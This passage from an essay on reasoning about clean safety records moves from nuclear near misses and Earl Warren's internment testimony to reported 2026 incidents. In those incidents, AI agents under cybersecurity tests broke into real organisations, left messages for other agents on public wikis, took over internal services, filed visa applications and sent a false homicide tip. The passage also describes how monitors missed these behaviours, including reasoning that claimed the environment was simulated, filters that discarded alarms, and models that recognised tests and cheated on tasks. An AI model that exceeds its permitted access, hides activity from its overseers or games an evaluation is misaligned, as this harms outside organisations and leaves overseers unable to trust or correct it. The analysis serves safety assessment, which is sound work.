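Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors. If such wars were common, people would rebuild and later generations would find the traces, a point Taylor credits to Michael Vassar. A single accidental explosion would leave millions of witnesses. The anthropic shadow therefore has little bearing on most of what could have gone wrong, and the close calls have to be judged like other near misses, by what kept them from becoming disasters.

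In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the weapons laboratory Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

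Years later, in a Sandia film, the engineer Bill Stevens said people could describe Goldsboro as a case where the bomb worked exactly as designed, or as one where all but one switch operated and the last one prevented an explosion. His colleague Charlie Burks added that similar switches had been set off by accident about thirty times. A barrier did stop the explosion, so the outcome wasn't pure luck, but a barrier with that history deserves only limited trust.

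On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker when a new satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and that his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, might well have reported an attack.

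If Petrov was right about his colleagues, it was luck that he was the duty officer that night. But he could not launch anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no launch decision could have rested on a single warning system, and that radar and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. This may well be true, but because Petrov stopped the alarm, that night did not test those later checks, just as the near miss at Davis-Besse did not test the emergency cooling.

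An American false alarm is better evidence for trusting the controls. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise made warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The cross-check was part of the system, and it would probably have worked on most other days.

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed dozens of alleged close calls in 2017 and argued that prudence and well-designed controls, not luck, explain why none led to the use of nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, was much less reassured by the American archives he studied for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more support for the theory that complicated, tightly connected systems will have accidents whatever their managers do than for the theory that careful organisations can run dangerous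 technology almost without failure.

Some of Sagan's cases began with the safety measures themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm went off and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

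*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 review by the think tank Chatham House, examined 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. It concluded that people had repeatedly prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against orders or procedure. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the review, argued in 2017 that scholars and officials too readily assume that a crisis that ended well was under control. If the good outcome required luck, he says, it doesn't prove that anyone could manage the next crisis.

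Tertrais and Pelopidas could each be right about different cases. The 1979 alert is fair evidence that cross-checking works, but the Petrov incident is hardly evidence that Soviet controls did. Counting the cases also requires knowing how many remain secret. Jones's memo on Goldsboro took 44 years to become public, so the absence of recent close calls from the public record is very weak evidence that none occurred.

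### Earl Warren and the ominous silence

The opposite mistake is to treat a clean record as a sign of danger. In February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a congressional committee held hearings in San Francisco on whether to move people of Japanese descent away from the coast. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, spoke in favour. According to Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (2021), he told the committee that the absence of sabotage in the state, which had relieved many people, was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said it convinced him, perhaps more than anything else, that the sabotage had been timed for later, just as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been timed.

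Warren had been worried for some time. An article on the history site Bunk quotes him warning in the spring of 1941 that hostile powers were already trying to organise a *fifth column*, a group that secretly helps an enemy from within. Mike Masaoka, in *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942*, quotes him as saying it was "just not realistic" to believe Japan had no such plans for California. Masaoka led the Japanese American Citizens League at the time.

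In the hearings transcribed in *National Defense Migration*, Warren also offered maps as evidence. He had asked district attorneys to map all the land that Japanese Americans and Japanese immigrants owned or occupied. In the Santa Maria Valley, which had airfields, oil fields and power lines, their farms lay beside every important site. The neighbouring Santa Ynez Valley had equally good land but no strategic sites and no Japanese residents. Warren thought this looked like more than coincidence.

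The comparison between the valleys was at least the right kind of evidence, because it could have come out differently. But Warren's list of strategic sites included highways, telephone lines, reservoirs and usable beaches, and it would be hard to farm in coastal California without being near one of them. He had asked only for maps of Japanese-held land, so they could not show whether other farmers lived any further away. When a congressman asked whether the buyers might have been shrewd investors, Warren said it was possible but that he doubted it. He accepted that some of the locations were coincidence, but he thought Pearl Harbor showed there was a pattern.

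The argument from silence was much worse. To see why, suppose someone at the start of the war thought there was a 60% chance that California had no saboteurs, a 30% chance that it had disorganised ones and a 10% chance of a disciplined plot. Eleven weeks then passed without sabotage.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of eleven quiet weeks | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 60% | 100% | 80% |
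| Disorganised saboteurs | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| A disciplined plot | 10% | 90% | 12% |

Warren was right that the silence makes a disciplined plot slightly more likely, because it nearly rules out saboteurs who can't wait. But he missed that it also lowers the chance that there are any saboteurs from 40% to 20%.

Silence can occasionally be a bad sign. If guerrillas shell a garrison every night and suddenly stop, the garrison has reason to worry, since they may be saving their shells for an assault. The silence is a warning only because the shelling would probably have continued if no assault were coming. The same reasoning doesn't apply to California, which had no regular sabotage to stop.

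The government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. A federal commission reported in the 1980s that no Japanese American or Japanese immigrant on the West Coast had committed a documented act of espionage or sabotage. After serving as Chief Justice of the United States, Warren wrote in his memoirs that he deeply regretted his testimony.

### Conservation of expected evidence

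Warren would presumably have taken an act of sabotage as proof of danger too. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the rule that forbids this *conservation of expected evidence*. As he explains in a passage quoted by Econlib, a present belief has to be a weighted average of what the person would believe after each possible result:

P(danger) = P(incident) × P(danger | incident) + P(no incident) × P(danger | no incident)

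In the example above, sabotage had a 25% chance of occurring within eleven weeks, and it would have proved that saboteurs existed. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible later estimates average 25% × 100% + 75% × 20% = 40%, the person's original estimate. If an incident would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it, because the two results have to average to the present estimate.

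The reduction may be tiny. Yudkowsky's example is fossils, which form so rarely that failing to find a particular one is weak evidence that the animal never existed. Similarly, someone might think there is a 30% chance that a program contains a backdoor, and a 2% chance that anyone would find it within a year if it exists. A year without a discovery lowers the 30% to 29.6%, so that person is right to stay worried but has no reason to become more worried.

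The rule also applies to people who find everything reassuring. If hearing that officers handled a false alarm well makes someone more confident in nuclear controls, hearing of no false alarms should make them slightly less confident. Someone who takes every close call as a warning must likewise find a decade with no reported close calls slightly reassuring, but only slightly, because close calls can be kept secret.

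People who believe in hidden failures usually stop letting evidence change their minds gradually, not all at once. A manager suspects a backdoor and hires reviewers, who find nothing. The manager decides it must be too subtle for them and hires better ones. When they find nothing either, the manager is impressed by how well the attacker hid it. Each step seems sensible because a failed search does make it more likely that any remaining backdoor is well hidden, but the manager has stopped asking whether there is a backdoor at all.

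The remedy is to write down, before the search, what each result would mean. Suppose the manager's 30% consists of a 20% chance of a backdoor that the reviewers would catch nine times in ten, and a 10% chance of one they could never catch. If they find nothing, the total should fall to about 15%. A second review of the same kind would lower it only to about 13%, and further reviews could never bring it below 12.5%, because none of them could catch the second kind of backdoor.

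A manager who has worked this out in advance can't treat the clean review as a reason for more suspicion, and can see that a different kind of check would be more useful than a third review. With xz, for example, someone could have compared the packaged release files with the public repository.

King does something similar for his own view. He says no number of strange coincidences would convince him that the anthropic shadow is real, because he thinks the reasoning is inconsistent. But he would count it as evidence if people who applied the idea to personal risks such as car crashes consistently made better decisions than people who didn't. This would be hard to test, but anyone who disagrees with him knows what to look for. The condition has to be one that could be met. A manager who will relax only when someone proves that no backdoor exists hasn't named any evidence that could be reassuring.

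## AI test incidents in 2026 that went unnoticed at first

In the summer of 2026, several organisations that test AI models searched records that had looked clean and found incidents. Developers routinely test whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack. They usually have it try to break into practice machines inside a *sandbox*, an environment that is supposed to have no open connection to the internet. Until mid-July, there was no publicly known case of a model attacking a real organisation during these tests.

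### How OpenAI learned about its own attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the intrusion through automated monitoring that uses AI to separate real threats from daily noise. The company could tell that AI agents were behind the intrusion, but not which model they ran on.

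The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later OpenAI received a security alert about activity inside its own network. That activity had played no part in the intrusion, and at first nobody saw a connection. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test.

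This was close to a chance discovery, because the alert was about OpenAI's own network, not its models' attacks on other companies. If the agents had left that network alone, the alert might never have come. Hugging Face's investigators would probably still have traced the attack eventually, because they had found the name of an OpenAI machine in their evidence.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published with it describe four occasions on which people saw something wrong:

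| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent leaving messages for other agents, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed, which agents turned out to have taken over | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
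| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on the internal network | Staff stopped the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed or failed to act on the earlier signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The mistake was harder to see at the time, because an alert about attack-like behaviour is easy to dismiss during a test in which models are told to attack things. The valgrind errors in xz were similarly easy to dismiss once a trusted maintainer had explained them.

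OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may well be right, but OpenAI has since used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour, so detecting this incident is an easier test for the monitors than detecting a new one.

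### Anthropic searches its old tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own past tests, which log everything a model did in each run. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the following day, the company had found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs and dated back to April.

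One of the three was the internal research model's attack that Anthropic later replayed. In all six runs, the model had an internet connection that it had been told did not exist. This fault came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, and neither company knew about it until the search. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, PyPI's automatic checks removed something harmful about an hour after the model uploaded it. The checks caught part of the incident, but Anthropic still did not learn that its own test was responsible.

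The July search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the many transcripts quickly, and the agent left out a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company came across the missing set, scanned it and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. *d* was zero for runs outside the July search, however carefully the company examined the rest.

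Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not comparable to the rate of three in 141,006, because many of the added transcripts came from work in which a model had little reason to attack anyone. Including them increased exposure much less than it increased the transcript count. The wider search is valuable because it covers places the first one left out, but its total is little help in estimating how often a cybersecurity test goes wrong.

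### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began checking within minutes and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

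AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Automated scans and expert readers found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer's review worked as a barrier, one that xz lacked by 2024 because the attacker was a maintainer. But AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and other maintainers may not be as careful.

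AISI was also lucky in how it found out. The alert responded to the route the data took, not to what the agent was doing, so an agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI says that real-time monitoring of the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

Nine of the ten runs were among 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth was among 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had a clean record over 44 runs. If AISI divided those evenly, each model had about nine, which is too few to show much. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, in 21% of runs, would get through nine runs without a problem about 12% of the time.

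AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, about 1,900 times the rate at which Anthropic's first search found break-ins. Several differences could explain the gap:

- AISI counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems.
- AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and a mistake in some of its instructions made the agents think they could not solve the task as intended.
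- Experts could examine 122 runs much more closely than anyone could examine 141,006.

The second item on that list raises the failure rate and the third raises *d*. The counts alone can't separate the two.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and said it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

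### What other companies and outsiders found

In early August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also attacked another company during a test by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted by The News, called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that models took offensive actions in the real world after its test environments mistakenly gave them internet access.

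Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular. The programmer Willison (2026), who keeps a running log of these incidents, notes that Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had not thought them worth announcing, because the model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real. Stopping is a good sign, but Anthropic's internal research model, which also stopped, did so in only 5.5% of replays.

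Other cases came to light because outsiders looked for them. On 11 May somebody began uploading hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the main registry for the programming language Ruby. The registry's staff noticed almost at once and suspended new accounts, but they didn't know who was responsible. Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, based mostly on a study of the packages, which were still publicly available. OpenAI was investigating the report, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

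The same three researchers and a colleague had already found OpenAI agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, and OpenAI confirmed this. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had been active there too, apparently since 12 May.

These cases show that an incident enters the public record only if somebody notices it, somebody traces it to an AI developer, and somebody who knows tells the public. RubyGems and Hugging Face noticed attacks but could not trace them. Google traced its incidents but told nobody outside the company for about two months. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance of success, *d* for the public record is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

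| Incident | When it happened | When somebody traced it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic found transcripts its first search had missed |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three | April | July | Search of old transcripts |
| RubyGems | From 11 May | September | Outside researchers studied public packages |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert about something else |
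| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | General network alert |

The incidents from the first half of the year took months to trace, while those from July took only days. Some of that improvement may be real, because people knew what to look for after OpenAI's announcement. But the table can include only incidents that somebody has traced. If a July incident takes as long to surface as the January one did, nobody will know about it until early 2027.

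### What "no known incidents" was worth

At the end of June 2026, no AI model was publicly known to have attacked a real organisation during testing or training. At least seven cases had already occurred, if RubyGems counts: two of Anthropic's, in January and April, three of Google's in May, and the activity on the wikis and RubyGems.

Suppose the public hears about each case with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that it hears about none of seven is (1 − *d*)^7. The likelihood ratio below compares a world in which no model had attacked anyone, where silence is certain, with a world in which seven such attacks had happened:

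| Detection probability (*d*) | Chance of hearing nothing after seven incidents | Likelihood ratio of the silence | Probability of no incidents, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 128 | 99% |
| 20% | 21% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 5% | 70% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 1% | 93% | 1.07 | 52% |

In June nobody could have been sure which row applied, but an insider could have learned a lot, even without discovering an incident, by asking who was reading the logs. Anthropic concedes that neither it nor Irregular had reviewed transcripts or network logs thoroughly enough, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. These facts suggest that the lower rows applied, where the clean record was almost no evidence of safety.

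Seven incidents without one public report are evidence about *d*. If the seven were independent, any *d* above about 35% would have made that outcome less than 5% likely, and incidents that are still hidden would lower the 35% threshold further. The seven cases are weaker evidence than seven unrelated ones would be, because Irregular built or ran the tests in five of them, and a blind spot shared by several tests can hide all their failures together.

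The rule of three would also have misled anyone who applied it to Anthropic's runs before the search. With no recorded failures in 141,006 runs, the rule gives an upper limit of three failed runs, but the search found six. Four of the six were repeats of one test against the same target, so the runs violated the rule's assumption of independence, as well as its assumption that every failure is noticed.

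### Why Anthropic's two scans cannot count what is left

Anthropic found three incidents in its first scan and four in its widest one, and three appeared in both. The capture–recapture formula, which estimates a total from the overlap between searches, gives

3 × 4 / 3 = 4

The small-sample correction gives the same answer, (4 × 5)/4 − 1 = 4, so Anthropic appears to have found every incident.

The formula requires independent searches, but these scans were not independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wide scan. Both scans also searched for internet access and used AI to review the transcripts, so if one could not detect an incident, the other might well have missed it too.

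An Anthropic experiment shows how different checks might share a weakness. The company tested whether new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it reported in July. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's persuasive reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had made a milder version of the same mistake. In July it described the incidents as mainly operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The wide scan did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it did not completely share this weakness, but it might have missed a less conspicuous incident with equally persuasive reasoning.

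The four known incidents are better treated as seeded faults for the wide scan, which caught all of them. With so few seeds, even a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time. If there were four more incidents, that scan would have about an 8% chance of missing them all, so a handful could remain. The seeds may also have been too easy to find, because an earlier search had already found all four.

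Anthropic's conclusion also covers only cases as severe as the four. In October the company disclosed that its agents had filled in visa applications on a US government website, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reported that an agent had also sent a false homicide tip to the authorities in Philadelphia. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), one of the 20 applications dated from May and the other 19 from August, after Anthropic had begun searching for incidents. None of the applications had been processed. These cases were arguably less serious than breaking into a company, so they don't contradict the scan's result, but they show that the result didn't mean there were no other incidents.

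On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. Within seven weeks, outsiders had published findings about the wikis and RubyGems. Willison (2026), *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, offers two explanations for why RubyGems had not heard from OpenAI by then. Either the company could not find the attack in its own logs, or it found the attack and kept quiet. If it could not find the attack, outsiders searching public traces had found what a developer with full access missed.

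Searches by outsiders are much closer to what capture–recapture needs. In August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If METR chose its own sample and search method, finding an incident that Anthropic had missed would be informative. Finding only the known four would be informative too, although METR and Anthropic might have missed the same well-hidden cases.

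### Tests without the usual safeguards

All of these incidents happened while organisations were testing or training models, and the cybersecurity tests ran without many of the usual safeguards. Companies remove misuse filters from such tests to see what a model can do when nothing blocks it. A failure rate from these tests is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in public use.

The companies' experiments suggest that the safeguards matter a lot. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported. Both companies were testing against incidents they had already studied, so success was more likely than it would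 be against new ones.

The models in Anthropic's tests had been through their normal safety training, but it did not prevent the break-ins. The circumstances were unusual because the instructions asked for an attack and wrongly told the model that it was offline. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

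## What a clean record says about deployed AI safeguards

A *safeguard* is a barrier on an AI system, such as safety training, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or monitoring of what the model does. The tests in the summer of 2026 ran without many of these safeguards. Most people use AI models with them on, and at least one formal safety review has relied partly on the record of that use.

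In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the risk of *sabotage*, in which a model acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might plant a backdoor in its developer's code or skew the results of safety research. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated this risk "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, but wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident if the public had not been using the model for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

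The reviewers thought some of the other evidence was weak. Much of Anthropic's testing used artificial situations that the model could have recognised as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, none of it severe, and suspected there was more. For example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

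### What a few weeks of public use can show

The absence of "dramatic new capability demonstrations" is fairly good evidence about what the model can do. Many users try to get impressive results from a new model and publicize their successes, so *d* is high. METR also had little other evidence. Anthropic had mainly relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up.

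The absence of "major incidents" is weaker evidence about sabotage, because sabotage does its harm later. If a model had skewed a safety experiment in February, nobody would have seen an incident by March. Models have also had fewer opportunities for sabotage than their total hours of use suggest, since an hour spent helping somebody with an essay gives a model no chance to sabotage anything important. Most of the opportunities are inside AI companies and governments, whose records are largely private.

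Anthropic argued that people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors so widely that somebody would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals. It said this clean-record argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not much less capable than the new one, and was watched closely. Anthropic also accepted that a model might do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught, but thought this was very unlikely to develop without earlier failures that revealed it.

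The report says that, for over 90% of Anthropic's employees, a second Claude model checked at least a tenth of the file edits and commands made by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. At those rates, it would flag a single harmful command about 9% of the time. It would flag sabotage spread over 30 commands about 94% of the time, if the chance of catching each command were independent of the others. The real figures may be higher because the monitor also read the other actions in each session it sampled.

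But the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter. Employees were also supposed to approve unfamiliar commands, but Anthropic found this check weak. This was probably the low-prevalence effect again, since almost none of the commands were malicious and people had stopped being careful.

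METR recommended checking nearly all of Claude Code's actions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), says Anthropic had greatly extended its monitoring by August. The filter for false alarms was still a problem because it also discarded most of the true alarms in two of the company's tests.

### Why silence about misuse is ambiguous

A year without any report that an AI model helped someone build a weapon may mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody capable tried, or that somebody succeeded and nobody discovered that a model had helped.

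Suppose 1% of serious attempts do harm despite a good safeguard, and 50% do harm despite a poor one. A serious attempt is one by somebody who needs only the model's help to succeed. Suppose also that the harm is easy to notice and that people trace it to the model 90% of the time. Each serious attempt then has a 0.9% chance of ending in a recorded incident if the safeguard is good and a 45% chance if it is poor.

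| Serious attempts in the year | Chance of a clean record, good safeguard | Chance of a clean record, poor safeguard | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the safeguard is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 55% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 17% | 5.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.3% | 361 | 99.7% |

A year without incidents can be nearly conclusive evidence that a safeguard works or no evidence at all, depending on how many people tried to get past it. Outsiders rarely know that number. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody tried and a 20% chance of ten attempts should be only 55% confident in the safeguard after such a year. They should also raise their probability that nobody tried from 80% to 90%, so the year is mostly evidence about whether anyone tried.

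Less conspicuous harm, such as fraud, is harder to trace. If people trace only 5% of cases to the model, a clean record after ten known attempts raises confidence in the safeguard only from 50% to 56%.

It matters which explanation is right, because a good safeguard will probably still work next year if attackers don't learn to get around it, while a shortage of attackers could end at any time without any change to the model.

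Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the record for misuse in general is far from clean. But Anthropic caught these cases, and we can infer little from them about how many it missed or about rarer kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons.

### Eleven months without a filter

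From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were accidentally off on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording suspicious traffic. The platforms' clean record for those eleven months was almost no evidence of safety, because the system would not have recorded an attempt at misuse.

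Anthropic then had a Claude model read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This result is more informative than a clean record from a system with working filters, because the filters can't be the reason for it. If the search missed nobody, the rule of three puts the share of contractors who misused the models at no more than 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. (Counting people is safer than counting exchanges, because one person's exchanges are not independent.) At that rate, a service with 100 million users could still have 6,000 people misusing it. The contractors also probably assumed that the filters were on, so anyone who wanted to misuse the models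 may not have tried.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company retrospectively changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

### Models that recognise a test

*Misbehaviour* means that the model itself acts against the wishes of its users or developer. It raises a problem that bridges and rockets don't, because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In Anthropic's main behavioural tests, its model Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It did so more often in the situations that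 mattered most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises are not evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose it recognises 900 out of 1,000 tests and behaves well in all 1,000. Only the other 100 count, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on how often it misbehaves in real use, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 tests would give. An assessor who does not know how many tests the model recognised cannot calculate this limit. For this reason, METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often the model recognised tests and how that changed the results.

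Believing that it is in a test can make a model behave better or worse. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which placed a model in simulated companies, the model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, models kept attacking real organisations partly because they had wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. An assessor can't correct for both effects by adding a margin to the test results.

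Public use avoids some of this trouble, since most of it is not a test. Anthropic argued that if its models were behaving well only for tests, their behaviour should have become noticeably worse after release, at least when they were confident that nobody was testing them. It had seen no major change. That is reasonable evidence against crude deception, but Anthropic conceded that it could not by itself rule out models that consistently evade detection. Evasion may also be getting easier to miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

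### New versions restart the count

A component usually counts as a different one after even a single bug fix, and AI developers make much bigger changes. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good record. METR, which had seen confidential details of the training changes, thought the differences were too large for strong assurance. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous, but it suggests that the rate of at least one kind of misbehavior changed a lot from one version to the next.

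Anthropic did at least say in advance when its argument would need review, for example if a new model had five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or an improvement equivalent to five times as much computing power. This commitment is useful because it is hard to reinterpret later. But by the start of September 2026 Anthropic had introduced at least six successors to Opus 4.6, or nearly one a month, and a model replaced within weeks can't build up a long record.

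One way around this is to count models instead of hours, treating each as a product of the same training process, much as Littlewood and Strigini did for methods of software development. But we would need 98 models without dangerous goals to be 99% confident that the next one has none, and the training process would change many times before then.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Some misbehaviour appears only when a very large number of people use a model. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million exchanges, 100,000 tests have a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion exchanges with the public would produce it about 100 times.

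Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict rare bad behaviour from tests in which it never occurs. They estimated the chance that each test question would produce the behaviour, even when that chance was tiny. Researchers can often do this without waiting for a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, from which they can calculate how likely a particular answer is.

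They then looked at the most dangerous questions. As the number of questions *n* grows, the largest of these probabilities, *p*, tends to grow according to

−ln(*p*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from the test results. Each tenfold increase in questions therefore multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75:

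| Number of questions | Chance that the most dangerous one causes the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a trillion | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 115,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,300 | Forecast |

No failures would appear in the first 1,000 questions, but the trend is already a warning. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts based on such trends could work for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power.

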